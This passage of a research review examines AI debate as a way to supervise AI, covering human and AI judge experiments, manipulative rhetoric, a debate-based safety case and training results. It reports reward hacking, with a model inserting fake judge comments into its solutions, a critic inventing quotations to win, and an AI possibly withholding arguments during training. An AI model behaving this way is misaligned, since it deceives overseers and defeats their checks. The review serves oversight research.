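Neither of the additional gains is statistically significant by itself, but the three groups together improved by ten points from close to chance. If the debates had changed people's answers at random, a split as uneven as 58 corrected to 25 misled would occur less than once in a thousand times. This is much firmer evidence than the headline comparison, and it suggests the true gain is nearer to 10 points than to 16. About 18 in every 100 debates corrected someone and 8 misled someone, close to the figures for COVID-19.

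Debate's lead over consultancy is less certain. It is also about ten points if we use all three debate groups, but with only 80 people in the consultancy group, chance could produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

There are also some doubts about the data. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and dropped roughly a quarter of them, some for failing an attention check or finishing too fast, and others at random to balance the two kinds of prior belief. No specialist checked the 100 pairs of statements. The study had many judges but only ten general subjects, so a few easy subjects could strongly affect the results.

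### When the judge starts out wrong

This experiment is a better test of false beliefs than the one on COVID-19, because here the general belief affected people's answers. Someone who thinks nobody has built a supersonic aircraft will naturally prefer the statement about failed research. Across the three debate groups, people who began with the false general belief chose the right statement 28% of the time before the debate and 44% after it. Those who began with the true belief went from 65% to 70%.

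Debate helped most where judges were most mistaken, although those judges also had more room to improve. Even after the debate, people who had started with the false belief were still less accurate than chance. Three short turns evidently reduced the effect of a mistaken belief without removing it, and these were subjects on which few people have an emotional or political reason to keep believing something false.

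Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same general subject. After reading the debate about the American ban, for example, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58% of the time, almost the same rate as people who answered a question about the statement whose debate they had read. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions.

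That may be so, but 58% of 89 people is again too close to half to rule out guessing. If the effect is real, many of these debates may have depended on a single fact that one side knew and the judge didn't, which is the easiest case for debate. For example, a judge who learns that Concorde carried passengers can answer both questions without following the rest of either argument.

Judges became more confident in both conditions. Their confidence rose more in consultancy, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, even though their accuracy fell slightly. In the main debate group it rose from 58 to 68. High confidence after a debate was some indication of accuracy, since judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74% of the time.

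### Detective stories and persuasive wording

In a 2026 experiment on manipulative rhetoric, Liu and colleagues instructed debaters to exploit a weakness in how people judge arguments, which none of the debaters so far had been told to do. The experiment used four short detective stories with published solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom readers had often picked. The judge hadn't read the story and had to rely on what the debaters said.

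Each side spoke three times, first setting the scene with facts that suited its case, then making its accusation, and finally answering the other side. The debaters could interpret the story's facts but couldn't make any up. Of the 369 participants, 72 read an unaltered debate. The other 297 read one in which Liu and colleagues had rewritten one side's speeches in one of four ways, each meant to make an argument seem stronger than it was.

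Rewriting a side's speeches raised its chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). It did so whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for the four kinds of change ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. One of the changes also added another supporting reason from the story, so part of its effect could come from that reason rather than the presentation.

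The 8.6 points rest on the assumption that the rewriting helps both speakers about equally, which may not hold. In the unaltered debates, 71% of judges chose the suspect whom the first speaker accused. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the first speaker's case, 67% did, so the rewriting gave no visible help. When they rewrote the second speaker's case, only 50% did. The rewriting thus seems to have helped mainly the side that was otherwise losing, though 72 unaltered debates are too few to be sure.

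Liu and colleagues used an altered debate only if at least one of six AI judges had changed its verdict toward the altered side and none had changed it the other way. If a version failed this test, they generated another. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure the effect of average manipulative rhetoric. They may be closer to the effect of rhetoric that debaters would learn through training, though training against human judges would select for what works on people and could produce something stronger.

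The other feature is that Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's as they were, which may make the rhetoric look more effective than it would be in a real exchange. The opponent still answered the original argument and had no chance to point out what was wrong with the new one. Schmid and Betsch found that exposing a science denier's technique reduced its effect. An honest debater might be able to do the same here, but this experiment didn't test that.

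### Judges who did no better than chance

The judges' low accuracy is more worrying than the effect of the rhetoric. Judges who read an unaltered debate found the culprit 37 times out of 72 (51%). With an altered debate they were right 52% of the time. The alterations didn't lower accuracy overall because they helped the honest side as often as the dishonest one, and accuracy was already close to chance.

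The stories weren't that hard to solve. Visitors to the website that published them can vote on which suspects are guilty. Of the guilty votes for the two suspects in the experiment, between 53% and 86% went to the culprit, depending on the story, averaging about 70%. These readers, who had the full text and no debaters, seem to have done much better than the judges, though the comparison is rough because the readers could consider every suspect.

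The format may have made the two cases look more equal than they were. Each debater followed a plan that set what kind of point to make in each speech, and an unaltered debate gave both sides the same number of reasons. The debaters also couldn't bring in new evidence in their last speech, so an honest debater who needed another fact to answer an accusation couldn't add it then.

In one of the stories, judges who cited physical evidence were right more often. A diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The innocent suspect is a colonel with large coat pockets, and the culprit is a guest with a purse and pointed heels that leave marks in the carpet. The host had hung up the colonel's coat when he arrived, so the colonel wasn't wearing it when he left the room. Of the 34 judges who explained their choice by physical evidence such as the heels, 29 were right. Of the 16 others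 who gave an explanation, only 4 were right, and many of the 16 had focused on the pockets.

Across all four stories, judges who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. But physical evidence came up mostly in the two easier stories, so this doesn't show that telling judges to look for it would help.

The effect of speaking order is also hard to separate from differences between the stories. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which Liu and colleagues treat as an advantage of going first. But the honest side always spoke first in the same two stories, and judges who explained their answers did best on those two. The honest side may have won more often in those stories because the clues were better. In Barnes and McPartlon's tournament, the last team to speak had the advantage, so there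 is no general rule about which position is better.

Recognising the rhetoric helped judges to resist it but not to identify the dishonest side. The 88 judges who correctly identified the side Liu and colleagues had altered chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Their accuracy was 52%, against 51% for the others. This makes sense because the altered side was often the honest one, and a judge who marked it down for its style was then more likely to be wrong. Nearly half of the judges who read an unaltered debate also thought they had noticed bias.

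Judges' confidence wasn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. Those who gave the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time, whereas confident judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were right about three times in four. How far a supervisor can rely on a confident verdict therefore seems to depend on whether the debate gave the judge good grounds for confidence.

### Comparing the designs

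| Study | What the debaters had | Format | Right after debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | A text the judge hadn't fully read | One or two turns, no questions | No clear gain | The same task without arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | A hidden text, with quotations | Several rounds, questions allowed | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | A hidden text, with quotations | Several rounds | 88% | 60% unaided |
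| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (COVID-19) | Reference sources, with citations | Three rounds, questions allowed | 70% | 63% before the debate, 60% after consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues, main group | General knowledge | Three rounds, no questions | 58% | 41% before the debate, 49% after consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues, all three groups | General knowledge | Three rounds, no questions | 59% | 48% before the debate, 49% after consultancy |
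| Liu and colleagues, unaltered debates | A hidden story, retold by the debaters | Three speeches each, no questions | 51% | None |

Giving the debaters a text that the judge can't see doesn't guarantee that debate will help the judge. The two most successful experiments used a hidden text, but so did the two that found no benefit or left judges at chance. A hidden text isn't necessary either, because the general-knowledge debates produced a gain of about ten points without one. Hidden information mainly raises the possible gain, because judges have more to learn from quotations of a story they know nothing about than from debates on topics they have already heard about, such as masks or black holes.

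Quotation fits the pattern better, since both results above 80% come from debates in which the judge could read the source's exact words. The detective debates also drew on a text, but the judge had only the debaters' retellings of it. The COVID-19 debates fall in between, because citations let the judge see that a source existed, but the judge had to trust the debater's account of what it showed. But the experiments also differed in their subjects and debaters, so quotation may not account for all of the higher accuracy.

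The length of a debate matters less than the early null results suggested. Debates with only one or two turns did not make judges more accurate, but judges in the general-knowledge debates improved after reading at most 300 words from each side, and three speeches from each side did not clearly help judges in the detective cases. The rules on what debaters can do with extra turns may matter more. A reply that quotes the missing line from a story helps a judge more than another paragraph of interpretation.

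The evidence that interaction helps is the weakest. Judges could ask questions in some of the experiments where debate made them more accurate, but the general-knowledge judges improved without asking any. Only the people in consultancy could ask questions in that experiment, and they didn't improve. Questions probably help most when the debaters would otherwise miss what the judge has misunderstood, as happened in Irving and Askell's debate about theoretical computer science.

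None of these experiments reached the OpenAI team's standard of 90% accuracy. The two that came close used questions whose answers were in a document both debaters could quote. To separate the explanations, researchers could rerun the detective debates with the same stories and the same task for the judges, but let the debaters quote the text and answer each other freely.

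## What the human evidence implies for supervising AI by debate

In the experiments with known answers, judges were right about 50% to 88% of the time after a debate. Whether that is good enough depends on how a developer uses the verdicts. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works through one possible use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The one in this paper concerns a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person one to three weeks. The danger is that the AI sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

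Buhl and colleagues would have to defend the claims that training has made the AI good at debate, that an AI good at debate gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases, that further training during use keeps that share small, and that the AI can't do serious harm with so few errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI takes 1,000 actions in a project and would need 50 bad ones to sabotage it. An error rate of 1% allows about 10 bad actions, too few for sabotage, but a rate of 10% allows about 100.

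The second claim depends on human judgement. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process far too slow to run, in which the debaters produce every possible argument and counterargument and a person judges each line of argument where it ends. Debate is a shortcut that follows only one line and should reach the same answer. But if people misjudge the end points, the slow process gives wrong answers, and debate would give the same wrong answers even if it worked perfectly as a shortcut.

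In the sketch, an AI model that imitates human judges gives the verdicts, so its imitation must also be accurate. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, and don't think current techniques make the overall argument strong.

### Are the advocates equally able?

In human contests, one side often has the better advocate. Murder defendants in Philadelphia did better with a public defender than with an appointed private lawyer. Kovařík and Carey expect the stronger debater to have a similar advantage in AI debate, just as a strong Go player can win from a bad position. Using two copies of one system removes most of this problem, so the evidence about unequal lawyers matters less for AI than for courts.

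Even debaters of equal ability can be unevenly matched. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one copy of a model solved mathematics problems and another copy criticised the solutions. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, although many of the solutions were correct. The AI judge apparently preferred longer critiques. Limiting them to between 50 and 150 words restored the balance but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

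Even Michael and colleagues' experienced debaters sometimes misread the story, and stronger AI debaters should do so less often. Greater skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest side in Khan and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has shown that the same would be true if the debaters had nothing to quote.

### Can a person check the point in dispute?

Debate worked best when judges could check something for themselves, such as a line from a story or a step in a mathematics problem. Mock jurors who heard one expert criticise another's study only became more sceptical. This evidence should transfer well to debates between AI systems, because the limitation is in the judge, who is still a person.

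But in most experiments, the debaters' advantage is easy to remove. A judge can catch up with them by reading the missing page of a story, but no quotation would let her follow reasoning that is beyond her. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, identifies this as the core difficulty in designing such studies. Researchers imitate the gap between people and superhuman AI by hiding information from the judge or using a weaker AI as the judge, and it isn't clear how well either method represents the real gap.

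Some true answers may also have no step-by-step argument behind them. An experienced researcher may sense that a project will fail because she has seen many like it, much as the physicists in the OpenAI debates sensed that an approach was wrong. Buhl and colleagues worry about this, but more about false conclusions that have a convincing argument.

For example, a debater might argue that a model is safe because it passed a safety test, and that safe models can run without supervision. In the first step "safe" means that the model refuses dangerous requests, and in the second it means that the model won't deceive its developers. Both steps are true, but they don't show that the model can run without supervision. A judge who sees only one of the steps can't notice the change of meaning. Cross-examination can expose it, but prover-estimator debate, which was designed to deal with obfuscated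 arguments, doesn't.

A judge can also assess each piece of evidence correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from all of it together. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, think this is a particular danger when AI systems do safety research. Suppose ten tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they all fail when one shared assumption is false, and only then, the chance is 10%. A debate about any one test would not settle how the tests are related.

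Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing versions of debate have a good solution to this. Laboratory evidence supports their doubt, since most of Vespa and Wilson's judges failed to combine two biased reports that together revealed the answer. The experts in that game had no way to explain the connection between the reports. A debater could explain it, but the judge would then have to assess the explanation too.

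### When judges make the same mistake

Buhl and colleagues worry about systematic judging errors, not random ones. If a judge misreads one debate in five at random, honest arguments still win more often than dishonest ones, and training averages the mistakes out. But a debater can learn to cause systematic errors, perhaps with the kind of rhetoric that swayed judges in Liu and colleagues' detective debates.

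Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring human error in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can check the answers, and looking for known biases in subjects where they can't. They expect moral and emotional biases to matter less in AI research than in politics. Faulty reasoning would remain, and nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. They also suggest letting a debater block a question that people are likely to get wrong.

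Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, turns this suggestion into a rule. He assumes that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may replace the human answers to any questions he likes, up to that same share of all questions. If Alice can win whichever answers Bob changes, she can also win despite people's actual mistakes.

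Suppose Alice has five arguments for her claim, each sufficient by itself and each resting on one human answer. If Bob's allowance lets him change three of those answers, she still has two arguments left. But if her only argument has five steps that must all hold, Bob can defeat it by changing a single answer. The rule therefore protects the judge by making some true claims impossible to establish.

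The rule also depends on which questions are counted. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of a million ordinary questions. Trained debaters could steer every debate toward one of those 10,000 questions, and the judges would always be wrong even though their error rate on ordinary questions was still 1%. Irving points out that developers can see which questions trained debaters end up asking, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly. Developers can't learn much about this from experiments with untrained debaters.

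In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could know what share of human answers is wrong, since many of the questions have no known answer. Irving had two suggestions. Teams of experts with plenty of time can sometimes give better answers, and developers could estimate the error rate by comparing those with ordinary answers. They could also raise the allowance for human error until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". Developers would learn how much human error the system can guard against while still making useful progress, but the true amount might be larger.

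Wei Dai also doubted that many claims would survive the rule. If a debate is about one unusual computer program, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could change every relevant answer and stay within his allowance. This objection seems to me the more damaging one, because better measurement of human error wouldn't answer it.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing a hard task, and many of those mistakes are close to random, whereas manipulation produces mistakes in a predictable direction. The experiments support this distinction, but they give only a rough idea of how large the errors from manipulation could become.

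### Panels of judges

An obvious way to reduce mistakes is to use several judges and follow the majority. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century when this helps. If each judge is right with probability *p* and they make their mistakes independently, a majority of three is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

The first term is the probability that all three judges are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%, and larger panels do better still. But if each judge is right only 45% of the time, a majority of three is right 43% of the time and a majority of seven 39%. Majority voting therefore improves accuracy only when the individual judges are better than chance.

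A majority vote doesn't improve accuracy if the judges always make the same mistakes. Seven such judges who are each right 60% of the time have a majority that is also right 60% of the time. For a more realistic case, suppose that each judge is right 70% of the time in ordinary debates, which make up 80% of the total, but only 20% of the time in the rest, which use a trick. A single judge is then right in 60% of all debates and a panel of seven in 71%, but the panel is right in only 3% of the debates that use the trick.

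If debaters learned in training to use the trick in half of all debates, single judges and panels would both be right about 45% of the time. So a panel's advantage over single judges in a trial with untrained debaters could disappear after training.

In their experiment on little-known science, Carro and colleagues formed panels from people who had judged the same debates and counted each panel's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of the panels before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. When they gave more weight to confident people, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. They conclude that voting brought the largest gains of any method they tried with several judges.

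But most of that gain came from the debates. The individuals whose answers went into these votes were right about 47% of the time beforehand and 61% afterwards. Voting lowered accuracy before the debates, as Condorcet's theorem predicts when individual judges are right less than half the time, and this made the later improvement look larger. After the debates, majorities were only one or two points more accurate than individuals. The percentages fit 72 groups of about three people, whose majorities would have been right about 66% of the time if members had made independent mistakes. The shortfall is small enough to be chance, but the result doesn't suggest that voting improves accuracy much by itself.

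Weighting judges by confidence helps only if more confident judges are right more often, which was true in this experiment but not in the detective debates. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda, lists such weighting as an open question, along with whether judges should talk to each other before deciding.

Discussion didn't make Carro and colleagues' judges more accurate. After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it in small groups for up to ten minutes, and the number with the right answer went from 80 to 79. Groups did better when they solved the four-card puzzle together, but they could work out the answer from the cards in front of them. People who had just read about supersonic aircraft had nothing further to check.

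AI panels did worse. Carro and colleagues gave copies of one model different starting beliefs and had them discuss each debate in groups of three. Judges who disagreed with the majority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Lone dissenters gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (26% compared with 18%).

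Mixing different models and giving them different personas helped. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in mixed panels of seven, but lowered it from 51% to 48% in panels of seven copies of one model. The copies' behaviour may partly reflect how firmly each one held the belief the researchers had given it, so it is weak evidence that falsehood is more persuasive and better evidence that copies of one model don't provide independent opinions.

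Two studies measured how much AI judges' mistakes overlap on tasks other than debate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between judges' errors in panels of Qwen3 models, and 0.66 to 0.71 in panels of MiniMax models. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, and its best single judge was right 89.55% of the time.

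*SLMJury* also gives a formula for how far voting reduces random variation. With *K* judges and an average error correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth about

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Seven judges with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.04 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.7 they are worth 1.35. The comparable figure for people judging the same debate would be very useful, and researchers could calculate it from experiments in which several people read each transcript.

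### Replacing the human judge

Training requires far more verdicts than people can give, so developers will probably use AI judges for most of them. Results from human judges may not apply to AI judges. When Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges, without planting any beliefs, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2. It fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, which could be chance, and from 72% to 48% for the small model Gemma-3-4B. The larger models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from the debates.

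Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend an answer it judged incorrect, which is closer to Irving and colleagues' original idea than assigning sides. The study compared this setup with one in which the judge heard only from the solver.

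Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Accepting a wrong solution is the error that matters most in training, because it rewards the model for producing that solution.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less when they had a critic. Without one, one judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With one, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and mostly summarised what the two sides had said. The mock jurors who heard opposing experts may have done something similar, though they had less chance of checking the science. Because they studied only five pairs of models, Elasky and colleagues treat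 their explanation as a hypothesis.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The critic had read the solution before its first speech, so that speech was already a reply, and the judge could see the whole problem. These conditions may explain the apparent conflict with the human debates about stories hidden from the judge, where a reply could supply the context of a misleading quotation.

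### What training finds first

A method that labels ordinary answers correctly may still fail once a model has practised against it. Human experiments offer limited evidence on this, because most give people only a few rounds or a few hours of practice, and many people dislike lying. Even so, the senders in Minozzi and Woon's game exaggerated more over time, and the dishonest physics debaters found a new trick almost every time the rules changed.

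*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports the most direct test so far. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family was trained on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When it trained without a critic, it learned to write fake comments from the judge into its solutions. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

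With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Accuracy without a critic peaked at 72.6%, and training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers who don't know the answers can't tell when to stop training.

Instructions to the debaters had little lasting effect. The researchers told the critic to admit when a solution was correct, but by late in training it rarely did. In another test they told the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode that instruction too, and the solver ended up about as accurate as usual. This is encouraging because it suggests that solving the problem was an easier way to win than lying. But prompting a model to give wrong answers produces only a mild form of dishonesty, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might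 be harder to change.

The critic's behaviour is more troubling. When the judge was weakened, the critic invented quotations from the solution and accused the solver of misreading the problem. The judge often believed the critic, even though it could see the solution. In the experiments with hidden stories, debaters could quote only what the text really contained. Automatic checks on quotations would be an easy safeguard.

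In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. It improved only slowly, although a critic trained just to recognise correct solutions learned to do so well. By contrast, a critic with no word limit had quickly learned to win by writing long critiques. These results suggest that a critic can learn to exploit a judge's weakness well before it learns to explain the truth well, and the researchers think debaters will probably exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also describe similar work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which training with debate also made answers more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge.

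A person might notice an invented quotation more easily than a small AI judge does. But training would favour mistakes that people don't notice. If an AI makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers catch 90 of them, training removes those 90 and leaves the 10 that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues add that an AI's mistakes may not resemble the human ones that reviewers have learned to look for.

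Buhl and colleagues' safety case also depends on the AI trying its best arguments during training. An AI might deliberately avoid an argument so that training never reinforces it, for instance because it doesn't want people to learn about a strong objection. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out. We can learn almost nothing about this problem from human experiments, because the debaters had every reason to win and no reason to keep a strategy from being discovered.

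### A right verdict and a wrong impression

Even a judge who always picks the right answer could form false beliefs about something else. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and is also trying to convince the judge that poor maintenance caused the damage. Suppose the bridge has six serious defects, three from poor maintenance and three from faulty design, and any three are enough to prove it unsafe. The debater describes only the three maintenance defects. Everything it says is true and the verdict is correct, but the judge blames the wrong people, or only some of those responsible.

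The opponent has no reason to correct this impression, because it is arguing that the bridge is safe and mentioning three more defects would hurt its case. The usual argument for debate, that each side will reveal what the other leaves out, applies only to facts that help one side win. The bridge is an invented example, but accurate claims also misled some people in Costello and colleagues' conversations about conspiracy theories.

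Holland and colleagues also prove a result about a formal version of debate in which one side estimates a probability at each step and the other can challenge an estimate that is too far off. The first side can shift every estimate slightly without losing. Suppose it says 51% instead of 50% at each of 10,000 steps, and the procedure then draws each outcome at the stated odds. About 5,100 outcomes go one way instead of 5,000, and that excess of 100 is twice the standard deviation of 50. Someone who reads the whole record can start to see the pattern, although no single estimate was far enough off to challenge.

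Their partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average error over many steps. Checking 100 steps together can reveal a steady bias about a tenth as large as the smallest one detectable in a single step, but the judge has more to verify. This would be harder to apply to the bridge, where the debater hasn't misreported anything. A second debate about what caused the damage would probably bring out the design defects, but someone has to think to ask for it.
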